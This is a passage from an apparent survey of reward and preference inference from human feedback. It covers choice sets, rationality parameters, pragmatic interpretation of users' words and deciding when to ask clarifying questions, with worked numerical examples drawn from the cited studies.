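The table applies the scheme to several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | The two on the screen | The chosen response |
| Thumbs up or down | Up or down | Up: the response given. Down: the response the user expected |
| Rewrite based on a reply | The original and the rewrite | The version marked as better |
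| Reply | Any sentence the user might have written | Responses that would satisfy the sentence |
| Written objective | Any objective the author might have written | The behavior it produces in the training setting |

When Jin and colleagues turn a reply into a preference pair, they replace the reply's unknown choice set with a known set of two options, even though the user never chose between them.

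Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions, in ten robot-control and driving environments. When the feedback was error-free, descriptions that scored whole groups of similar situations generally produced the best agents. This is encouraging for replies like "I prefer short summaries", which also cover many cases. But the researchers computed the feedback from the true reward, so the agents never had to work out what a description meant.

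### Praise, punishment and the choice to comment

To fit a thumbs down into the Bradley-Terry formula, Jeon and colleagues supply the missing second response. They draw on earlier experiments, in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Praise therefore stands for the response the user got, and punishment for the one they expected:

$$P(\text{praise} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(y))}{\exp(\beta\, r(y)) + \exp(\beta\, r(y_{\text{expected}}))}$$

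If a summary is worth 1 and $\beta$ is 1, a user who expected one worth 0 will praise it with probability 73%, and a user who expected one worth 2 will praise it with probability 27%. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right that people now expect more of models, the same response that drew thanks in 2019 could draw a complaint today. A system that treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as absolute scores would record this as a drop in quality.

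The formula also assumes that the user has to either praise or punish. Users of chat products usually do neither, as Nam and colleagues found with programmers.

Jeon and colleagues also treat a user's choice of which kind of feedback to give as evidence. They apply the formula first to the choice between kinds of feedback, with a separate rationality parameter, and then to the choice within the selected kind. In their simulation, a person watching a robot near lava could correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, switching the robot off was strong evidence that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the correction was also evidence that reaching the goal mattered. A learner that took the choice between kinds of feedback into account chose better behavior in new environments than one that ignored it, and the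 advantage grew as the simulated person made that choice more carefully.

In a chat, someone who types a correction when they could have clicked thumbs down may care more about getting a better answer than someone who clicks. But people may also type or click out of habit. Jeon and colleagues found that the method does substantial harm when people choose their feedback type at random but the learner assumes they choose deliberately. If people do choose with some care, misjudging how much care they take does little harm. Because the coding data contains so few clicks, it seems safer not to infer much from a missing click.

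### When the learner assumes the wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like paying more for fewer peanuts.

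A system can also misread a reply if it assumes the user considered options that never occurred to them. Suppose a user replies "Shorter" to a long summary. A shorter text is worth 1 to them and the long one 0. They would value a table at 2, but it hasn't occurred to them to ask for one. The system starts with even odds that a table is worth 2 or 0 to this user. If it assumes the user was only choosing between asking for a shorter text and leaving the summary alone, the reply provides no information about tables, and the odds stay even. If it assumes the user considered a table and decided against it, the probability it assigns to a table being worth 2 falls to 30%. More replies like this make the error worse, and after five the probability is down to 1.4%.

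Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating paths through grids with lava, and gave the learner various wrong assumptions about which paths those people could have chosen. They then measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the right choice set. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. Average regret was highest, at 2.06 with a maximum of 24.7, when the learner wrongly thought the best path was available to the person and also left out paths that were available. The person's choice can then be the worst path on the learner's list. In one case, the person had only bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the learner's list was shorter and had less lava, so the learner concluded that the person wanted long paths with plenty of lava.

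Researchers disagree about whether it is safer to assume the person had too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because if it contains everything the person could have done, it will usually contain something worse than what they did. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. Their example is a person with limited control of a robot arm who spills some coffee in every demonstration. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup upright infers that the person likes spilling. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly rational person, a learner that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing.

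The results are compatible because the effect of assuming a larger set depends on whether the person had the best option in mind. Freedman and colleagues' learner did slightly better with a larger set than with the right one when the person could have chosen the best option, but worse, with an average regret of 0.23, when they couldn't. Users can type anything, but they often don't know what a model can do, so the advice to assume a small set seems safer for replies. A system should be slow to conclude that users don't want something just because they never asked for it.

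A limited choice set can also help a learner detect wrong assumptions. If the person does something outside the set, that shows the learner's assumptions are wrong, and it can fall back on a safe default. A system that assumes users might say anything can't detect errors this way.

### When the learner trusts people too much

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how much weight the learner gives each choice. Suppose a user's reward is 1 higher for short summaries than for long ones, but the user chooses carelessly, with a true $\beta$ of 0.5. The user picks the short summary 62% of the time, so in ten comparisons there is about a 13% chance that they pick the long one six times or more. If they pick it exactly six times, a learner that started at even odds will lean toward the wrong length. It still gives the user's true preference a 27% probability if it assumes the right $\beta$, but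 less than 0.01% if it assumes a $\beta$ of 5.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grids, where overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it. They prove that when someone makes a mistake, the probability the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time limits this effect. With it, a learner using a $\beta$ of 5 would give the true reward a probability of 5.6% after one wrong click, instead of 0.7%.

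When a developer fits a reward model to a single source of feedback, the value of $\beta$ hardly matters, because only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the formula, so doubling one and halving the other predicts the same choices. When the developer mixes sources, $\beta$ matters a great deal because it determines how much each source counts. Suppose a developer assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for clicks and 5 for replies. If each click or reply favors one of two responses with a reward gap of 1, a single misread reply would cancel five correct clicks.

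The parameter also affects which kind of feedback is more informative. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, while a choice among a thousand equally likely sentences could convey about ten. But Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, which are choices from a very large set, are the most informative feedback only when people are highly rational. When people are careless, comparisons are more informative, because the learner can pick two options that differ in a way that matters, while a careless choice from a large set is often uninformative. Replies are also choices from a large set, so on this model their advantage depends on users choosing their words with some care.

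Ghosal and colleagues suggest measuring $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback, by asking people to pursue a goal the researchers already know and seeing how often they err. In a study with seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It did not harm learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A developer could measure $\beta$ for replies by giving people a goal for a summary and asking them to get the model to meet it, although people may write differently when the goal is not their own.

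A single number can't capture every kind of mistake. Careless errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that learners did far worse when they treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational than when they knew about the bias. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to a very wrong reward, but only with behavior constructed for the purpose. It also proves that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model under a milder condition, roughly that making an option better never makes people less likely to choose it. Praise may not meet this condition, since some users leave without a word once they have what they need, so very good answers could draw less thanks than decent ones.

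Some recent work lets $\beta$ vary within a dataset. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate the reward together with each rater's reliability, which they predict from information about the rater. They then choose the response with the highest lower bound on its reward instead of the one with the highest estimated reward, much as the robot in Lavaland planned for the worst case.

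Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set $\beta$ separately for each comparison. A language model estimates how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a known cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the less the comparison counts. They trained models on simulated choices in which the biased answer won three times out of four. With a fixed $\beta$, the trained model gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7% of the time, because lowering a fixed $\beta$ weakens every comparison equally and the biased majority still wins. With the adjusted $\beta$, it gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. The gains were large for biases the judging model could recognize and close to zero for the others.

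Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. Their test questions had correct answers, which they used to tune the method. Whether a summary should have three paragraphs or eight has no correct answer, so a developer who discounts a user's choice as biased could check that judgment only against what the user says next.

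## Inferring preferences from what people say

If a traveler tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also the most expensive on the list, the choice alone could mean that the traveler likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) points out that the wording helps distinguish the two explanations, because the traveler could have said "the expensive flight" instead. The difference matters on the next trip, when JetBlue may be the cheapest airline.

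Linguists call this pragmatic inference: working out what a speaker wants by asking why they said this and not something else.

### From literal meaning to what a speaker wants

The Rational Speech Act framework turns pragmatic inference into a calculation. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain it with a woman who says she ate some of the cookies. Her sentence would be true even if she had eaten them all, but most listeners conclude that she left a few. The framework reaches that conclusion in three steps:

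$$P_{\text{literal}}(s \mid u) \propto \mathcal{L}(u,s)$$

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(u,s))$$

$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(s \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here $u$ is what she says and $s$ is what happened. $\mathcal{L}(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true of $s$ and 0 if it isn't. $U(u,s)$ is how useful $u$ is, usually the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would give to $s$ after hearing $u$.

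Suppose she is equally likely to have eaten all the cookies or only part of them, and $\beta$ is 1. A literal listener who hears "some" still considers both equally likely, while one who hears "all" is certain she ate them all. If she ate them all, she is therefore twice as likely to say "all" as "some", so she says "some" one time in three. If she ate only part, she always says "some", because it is the only true option. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" puts the probability that she ate only part at 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

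Lin and colleagues apply this to preferences. Their speaker uses words both to get the right flight booked now and to describe what they like in general:

$$p(u \mid w, M) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid w, M) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w)$$

The weights $w$ represent how much the traveler cares about airline, price and other features, and $M$ is the list of flights. The action term is higher for phrases that would lead a listener to book the best flight under $w$. The reward term is higher for phrases that describe $w$, regardless of which flights are on the list. The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the more the speaker cares about the current booking alone. The agent infers $w$ from a phrase $u$ using Bayes' rule, multiplying $p(u \mid w, M)$ by its prior belief in each $w$.

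Suppose the list has an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight, and the traveler can say "the JetBlue flight", "the expensive flight" or "the cheap flight". The agent considers it equally likely that the traveler cares only about flying JetBlue, only about paying a high fare, or only about paying a low one. Two of the phrases pick out the JetBlue flight, so a traveler who wants it booked uses each of them half the time. A traveler who is describing their tastes uses the phrase that matches their preference 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The traveler says "the JetBlue flight". With $\alpha$ at 0.5, someone who cares only about flying JetBlue would say this with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.65.

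| What the traveler cares about | Before | Action term only | Reward term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying JetBlue | 33% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Flying expensively | 33% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Low fares | 33% | 0% | 10% | 5% |

If JetBlue is cheaper than Delta on the next trip, an agent that used only the action term has no basis for choosing between them. An agent that used both terms gives the JetBlue flight a 70% chance of being the right one. Travelers can like both JetBlue and low fares. Paying extra for JetBlue once shows only that the airline outweighed the price that day, so Lin and colleagues want the agent to stay unsure how much the traveler cares about price.

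### The flight-booking experiment

To see how people phrase such requests, Lin and colleagues paired online workers as customer and assistant in a flight-booking game. The customer received made-up preferences over eight flight features. In each of six rounds, both players saw three new flights. The customer described the best one in the first round, and after that the assistant could guess or take a small penalty for another description. The penalty for a wrong guess was four times the reward for a right one. The resulting dataset, FlightPref, contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

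The researchers then had their model play the assistant and tested what it had learned on 1,000 random sets of three flights. The full model picked the best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that treated language only as a description of preferences and 52.8% for one that treated it only as a way to indicate a flight. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and an agent that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%.

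Most of the gain over the pointer version came from reading the words as a description. Comparing the customer's phrase with what else they could have said also mattered. Two description-only versions that skipped this comparison and went straight from words to preferences scored only 53.6% and 52.7%.

Customers' flight choices became more useful as a game went on. Customers tended to repeat the same striking preferences, while every new choice gave some information about all eight features. The model's component for identifying which flight the customer meant was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds where it was wrong, the full model's lead over the description-only version after six utterances grew from about two points to six.

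These results probably overstate how well the method works a little. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the two players had understood each other best. The instructions also told customers to hope that their assistant would eventually book flights without help, which encouraged them to explain their tastes. Chatbot users usually get no such encouragement.

Some customers explained much more than others. One wrote, "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!", while another wrote only "the cheaper the better". The description-only version did better on remarks like the first, and the pointer version on remarks like the second. An agent that always used the better version in each round would have reached 62.9%.

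### Learning from comments on what the agent did

FlightPref customers described something they wanted, but chatbot users often react to something they have already received. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of reaction in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, using 104 pairs of people, each made up of a learner and a teacher. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect colored shapes. The teacher, who could see each shape's value (from −10 to 10 points), then sent the learner comments.

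Their method splits a comment into a sentiment $\zeta$, a number for how positive it is, and a target $f$, a list of the features it is about. It then assumes that the sentiment reflects how much the teacher values the target:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

This is linear regression, with the teacher's weights $w$ as the unknowns. It is Bayesian because the learner starts with a prior distribution over $w$ and updates it after each comment. Finding the regression target is the difficult part, and the method depends on the kind of comment.

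| Kind of feedback | Example from the experiment | Target | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | What the learner just collected | 63% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | What the learner should have collected | 6% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | The feature the teacher named | 34% |

Suppose a teacher writes that the light-blue squares are valuable, with a sentiment of +13. With the settings Sumers and colleagues used, the learner's estimate for blue squares jumps from 0 to 12.7, so it takes the comment almost entirely at face value. Now suppose the learner has collected three blue squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", with a sentiment of +17. Starting from zero again, the estimates rise to 19.8 for blue squares and 6.6 for yellow circles. The yellow circle may have been a mistake,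 but it gets credit because the praise was for the whole round. "Thanks, that's perfect" has the same problem when a summary contains one wrong number. (The estimates overshoot the game's maximum of 10, but only their relative sizes affect what the learner collects.)

Teachers mostly described features at first and switched to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Imperative comments were rare, probably because the best set of objects is hard to describe. They would be more common in a chat, where a request like "three paragraphs, please" is easy to make.

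Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners and paired them with 148 new participants. The literal learner used the regression unchanged. The pragmatic learner added two rules of thumb about how people talk. It counted a comment with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as approval, and it lowered the value of any feature the teacher didn't mention. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the earlier games to predict a teacher's preferences from a comment and the objects collected.

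| Learner | Average score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as people, even though only the people could see their score after each round. But people had to steer the robot under a time limit, while the artificial learners just picked a set of objects. The two rules helped most with descriptive feedback. In a separate test with only descriptive feedback, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal learner scored 40.6%.

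Lowering the value of everything the teacher left out suits a game in which teachers mostly name the good objects, but it would be a poor rule for feedback on an assistant's replies. A user who writes "Shorter" hasn't objected to the headings, the tone or anything else they didn't mention. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the opposite assumption for drivers who correct a semi-autonomous car. If a driver says to slow down near schools, the system treats the current lane and route as acceptable and mostly leaves its estimates of those preferences unchanged.

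*QuickLAP* also updates the regression approach, using a language model to interpret remarks. The model marks which features a remark is about, proposes a change to each weight, and gives a confidence level. The system treats the proposal as a noisy measurement of the change the driver wants, with more noise when confidence is low. "Stay away!" therefore changes the weights less than "Stay away from the cones!" In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, combining remarks with physical corrections cut the error in the learned weights by more than 70%, compared with learning from physical corrections alone or combining the two by simpler rules.

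### How far ahead the speaker is thinking

In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) suggest that whether people explain their tastes or say just enough to get one flight booked depends on how many future decisions they have in mind. They treat speaking as a form of reward design. A speaker chooses words based on the rewards the listener will earn by acting on them, much as an engineer writes an objective based on the behavior it will produce.

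The number of decisions the listener will make after hearing the words is the speaker's horizon, $H$. The speaker can see the options for the first decision but not for the later ones. *How to talk so AI will learn*, by the same researchers, defines the value of an utterance as

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

An instruction names an action, such as picking a particular mushroom. A description gives the value of a feature, such as how bad blue mushrooms are. Suppose "make this three paragraphs" is worth 10 to a user for today's summary but an average of only 2 for each later one, since later reports will have other lengths. "I like short summaries" is vaguer, so it is worth 8 today, but it is worth 6 for each later summary. The instruction is better if the user is thinking only of today. With one more summary to come, the description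 is better, because it averages 7 per summary and the instruction averages 6. With three more, the averages are 6.5 and 4.

In the researchers' simulations, speakers tended to give instructions when the horizon was short and used only descriptions when it was longer than two decisions. A listener who knew the horizon could infer the speaker's preferences from the words, and gained most when the horizon was short, because short-horizon speakers weren't trying to generalize. But when the speaker had a single decision in mind and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener overgeneralized and did worse than one who took the words literally. A chatbot would make this mistake if it took "make this three paragraphs" to mean that the user always wants three paragraphs.

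To test the speaker model, the researchers had 99 people act as mushroom guides, choosing one piece of advice for each of 28 tourists. Every tourist was about to visit a patch the guide could see, and some would then visit one or three more that nobody could see yet. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists with a single stop and descriptions to the rest, and all but three used both. They departed from the model in one respect, regularly preferring a true description even when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more. Under the model, a speaker who cares only about the listener's rewards should sometimes exaggerate, for example by overstating how good spotted mushrooms are to make sure the tourist picks one.

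### When people are not trying to teach

A learner that reads this much into people's words assumes they chose those words with the learner in mind. A user who types "shorter" on the way into a meeting may not have done that. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to treat a literal person, who is just pursuing their own goal, as a teacher, or to treat a teacher as a literal person.

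In one example, a robot watches someone cross a park and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person walks on the grass half the time and the pavement the other half, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it becomes certain, which is a mistake when the person is actually literal and the grass is allowed.

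Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking. Let $H_0$ be a literal person and $H_1$ a teacher, let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the learners that assume each of these, and let $U$ be the payoff that person and learner share:

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof has three steps, starting from the right. $R_1$ is by definition the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as $R_0$ does. A teacher adapts to the literal learner $R_0$, so $R_0$ does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person. $R_0$ is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with a literal person as $R_1$ does. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher therefore never does better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

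However, the ranking alone doesn't determine which assumption a developer should make. Suppose the four payoffs, from left to right, are 4, 5, 6 and 10. Taking a teacher literally loses 4 points, while treating a literal person as a teacher loses only 1. If half of all users are teachers, a learner that treats everyone as a teacher averages 7 points, compared with 5.5 for one that takes everyone literally. The theorem does guarantee that the literal learner has the better worst case, which here is 5 points instead of 4.

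Evidence from real people supports the teaching assumption less. Milli and Dragan reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which took away points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would share in its winnings. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the learner that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference could have been due to chance. Only 70% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of a literal person. In simulations, that mix lowered the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching by ten points, to 90%, which was too small a drop to explain its poor results with real people. Real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't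 identified.

A better model of people may not be enough to fix this. Milli and Dragan fitted a blend of the two models. It predicted people's behavior far better than either one alone, but a learner that used it inferred people's goals no more accurately. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want.

The proof's example carries over to the word "figures". Suppose three users want numbers in their summaries, and one of them calls these "figures" while the others say "data". Six users want charts, and two of them say "figures" while four say "graphs". One model has all these proportions right, while another wrongly assumes that two thirds of the users who want charts say "figures", so it predicts people's words less well. If the system starts at even odds between numbers and charts, the accurate model still gives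 even odds after a user says "figures". The wrong model makes charts twice as likely, which is the true ratio among the three users who said it. It reaches that ratio only because its error cancels the error in the starting odds, which should have been two to one in favor of charts. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would also reach the true ratio. A developer who improves only one part of the system can therefore make its conclusions worse.

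### Inferring the horizon as well

*How to talk so AI will learn* offers a partial answer to this objection. Instead of assuming a horizon, the listener treats it as one more unknown and adds up the possibilities:

$$P(w \mid u) \propto \sum_H P(u \mid w, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

The listener takes an instruction as evidence of a short horizon and draws narrow conclusions from it, while a description suggests a long horizon and supports broader conclusions. A chatbot would apply "make this one shorter" to the current conversation and add "I like short summaries" to the user's persona.

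The researchers applied several listeners to the mushroom guides' advice and measured the average reward each would earn on future patches. The literal listener earned 0.79, the one that inferred the horizon earned 0.94, and two that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. Even a listener given the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, because the guides didn't always use the horizon as modeled. Inferring the horizon allowed for guides who thought too far ahead or not far enough.

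This is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's result with the blended model, perhaps because the wording is a clue to the speaker's intentions. Instructions and descriptions are easy to tell apart, whereas a path across a grid looks much the same whether or not the walker is teaching. The listeners also had an easier task than they would in a chat. The guides picked their advice from menus, so the listeners had access to every option the guides could choose and what each one meant. The researchers had also used the same advice to tune how rational the guides were assumed to be. It is still unclear how much of the gain would remain with free text.

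### Language models as a model of the speaker

To invert a speaker model, a system needs the probability that a person with given preferences would say a particular sentence. Lin, Fried and colleagues got this probability by comparing each remark with a fixed list of short phrases from their training data. Abi Nader and colleagues consider it infeasible to specify how people produce free-form remarks, so *QuickLAP* uses the proposed change in weights instead. But a language model can assign a probability to any sentence, and some recent systems use that probability as the speaker model.

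*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns to play video games partly from other players' advice. The system keeps 20 candidate sets of rules for a game. For each set, it gives Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, a description of the rules and a request for advice to a future player, then computes how likely the model would be to write exactly the advice the system received. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely under rules in which yellow objects kill the player, so those rules gain probability. The system combines this evidence with what it observes while playing. It infers game rules rather than preferences, but the calculation would be the same with candidate preferences in place of candidate rules.

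Colas and colleagues acknowledge that Llama does not accurately model how people write. They argue that only the relative likelihoods matter, so it does no harm if Llama assigns every human sentence a low probability. This holds for errors that affect all candidate preferences equally. But if Llama overestimates how often people who want charts say "figures", the relative likelihoods will be wrong.

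In *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a shopping assistant compares only two hypotheses for each product, that the shopper wants it or that they don't. A fine-tuned model estimates how likely the shopper's last move would be under each hypothesis, and the assistant ranks products by the ratio. In one dialogue, a shopper agrees that a pair of blue jeans is the right size but still asks for other options, which makes more sense if they don't want the jeans. On two benchmarks, the assistant's top suggestion was right 38.8% and 39.4% of the time. Without the comparison, this fell to 31.9% and 34.0%. The system scores a structured summary of what the shopper is doing instead of the sentence itself, which makes the problem manageable but discards some of the wording.

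The shopping assistant lets preferences change during a conversation, but it considers only the products on display as possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the set of possible goals change as well. In its example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. The system keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, and a language model adds new ones, removes unlikely ones, and judges which of two sets of goals fits the conversation better. This also suits the user who realizes only after reading the first draft that they want a funnier wedding toast. The drawback is that the probabilities now come from a series of judgments by the model, and the researchers don't claim that these converge on the right answer.

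Asking a model to judge may still be safer than relying on the sentences it would write. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models were better at recognizing an appropriate remark than at producing one, especially when the right response was to reject a false assumption in a question. A system like Colas and colleagues' depends on the weaker skill, because it uses how likely the model itself is to write a sentence.

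Models also have to notice when a speaker doesn't talk as expected. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a block-building game and two simulated speakers, both of whom sometimes left out the color or number of blocks. "Pragmatic Pia" did so only when the builder could safely copy the missing detail from the previous step. With "Literal Lisa", copying it often led to the wrong structure. After each attempt, the builder learned what the speaker had meant.

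GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly filled in the details missing from Pia's instructions at least 88% of the time without any training on the task. GPT-5.1's confidence in its reading of incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia on a four-point scale. The difference was 0.28 points for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude, which read the two speakers' instructions in almost the same way. When the models could ask what the speaker meant for a small penalty, GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and the other two asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa.

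## Asking questions to learn a user's preferences

When a user requests a summary and says to "keep the figures", which could mean the numbers or the charts, a model can write the summary and wait for a correction, or it can ask first. Guessing takes no effort from the user when the guess is right, but the model learns only about problems the user notices and mentions. By asking, the model can choose which preference to learn about. The user's reply usually contains no conversational feedback, because there is no summary to judge yet.

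Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early test of this with 388 people. The study covered three topics: which articles a person would read, when stealing bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences, some labeled examples, and others spent five minutes answering questions that GPT-4 generated as it went along, an approach called generative elicitation. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments of new cases. Its predictions were better after yes-or-no questions than after written paragraphs on all three topics, though the study was too small to confirm this for the ethics topic. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing.

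GPT-4's only guidance was an instruction to ask something informative and easy to answer. Later systems calculate which question to ask.

### How much a question is expected to reveal

Let $\theta$ be what the user wants and $b(\theta)$ the probability the system gives to each possibility. Entropy measures how uncertain the system is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the system is certain. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer $a$:

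$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(b_{q,a})$$

Suppose the system assigns equal probability to the user meaning the numbers or the charts, which is an entropy of 1 bit. It could ask "Do you mean the numbers or the charts?", which users answer correctly 90% of the time because some misread it. Either answer raises the probability of the chosen option to 90% and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the question removes 0.53 bits.

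The system could instead ask "Is this for a presentation?" Suppose 80% of users who want charts would say yes, as would 40% of those who want numbers. A yes, which has a 60% chance, raises the probability of charts to 67% and leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. A no lowers it to 25% and leaves 0.81 bits. On average 0.88 bits remain, so this question removes only 0.12 bits.

*CLAIM* (2026) describes a system for real requests, whose possible meanings aren't listed in advance. The system has several language models answer the request and groups their answers by meaning. It measures the entropy over those groups, repeats this with a simulated reply to each candidate question, and picks the question that reduces entropy most.

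A user's answer can also help predict preferences the system never asks about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) describes a system called CAPE that learns from other users' profiles which preferences go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE may ask next about formal definitions. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole profile, and a language model writes a response to match. The researchers scored responses to simulated users on a scale where 0 is a response written without knowing the user and 100 is one written from the full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. On math problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions.

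However, asking no questions and assuming that each user had average preferences scored about 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Choosing the questions carefully instead of at random saved about one question per user. Bad questions can also make responses worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to a response that suited the user less than a generic one.

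### When a question is worth the interruption

Information gain doesn't show whether an answer would improve the response. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose asking only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost to the user. If the response is final, the system should ask when

$$\mathbb{E}_a\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_{q,a}}[r_\theta(y)]\right] - c(q) \;>\; \max_y \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}[r_\theta(y)]$$

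The left-hand side is the average value of the best response the system could write after the user answers, minus a penalty $c(q)$ for making the user read and answer the question. The right-hand side is the value of the best response the system could write now.

Suppose a summary with the right kind of figures is worth 2 to the user, one with the wrong kind is worth nothing, and each question lowers the total value by 0.3.

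| System's belief | Write now | Ask "Numbers or charts?" | Ask "For a presentation?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% numbers | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% numbers | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Either question is better than guessing at even odds, but neither is when the system is already 80% sure. The presentation question would still remove 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but numbers would remain the more likely preference after either answer, so the system would write the same summary with or without the question. The direct question stops being worthwhile once the system is 75% sure.

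The calculation changes again if the user can correct the summary. Suppose having to read and correct a wrong summary takes 0.5 off its value, and a correction always fixes the problem. At even odds, half of users have to make a correction, so writing first is worth 1.75. Asking first is worth 1.65, because every user has to answer the question and one in ten still has to make a correction. Writing first is therefore slightly better. It would be worse if the model emailed the summary straight to the board, or if the user wouldn't notice that the charts were missing.

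Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, makes this comparison by having a language model propose what the user might want and simulate the answers and corrections. In tests on ambiguous questions where a simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR was the only method compared that needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections. In a cooking task with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as a system that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. Giving it examples of other users' preferences raised the share to between 56% and 59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask.

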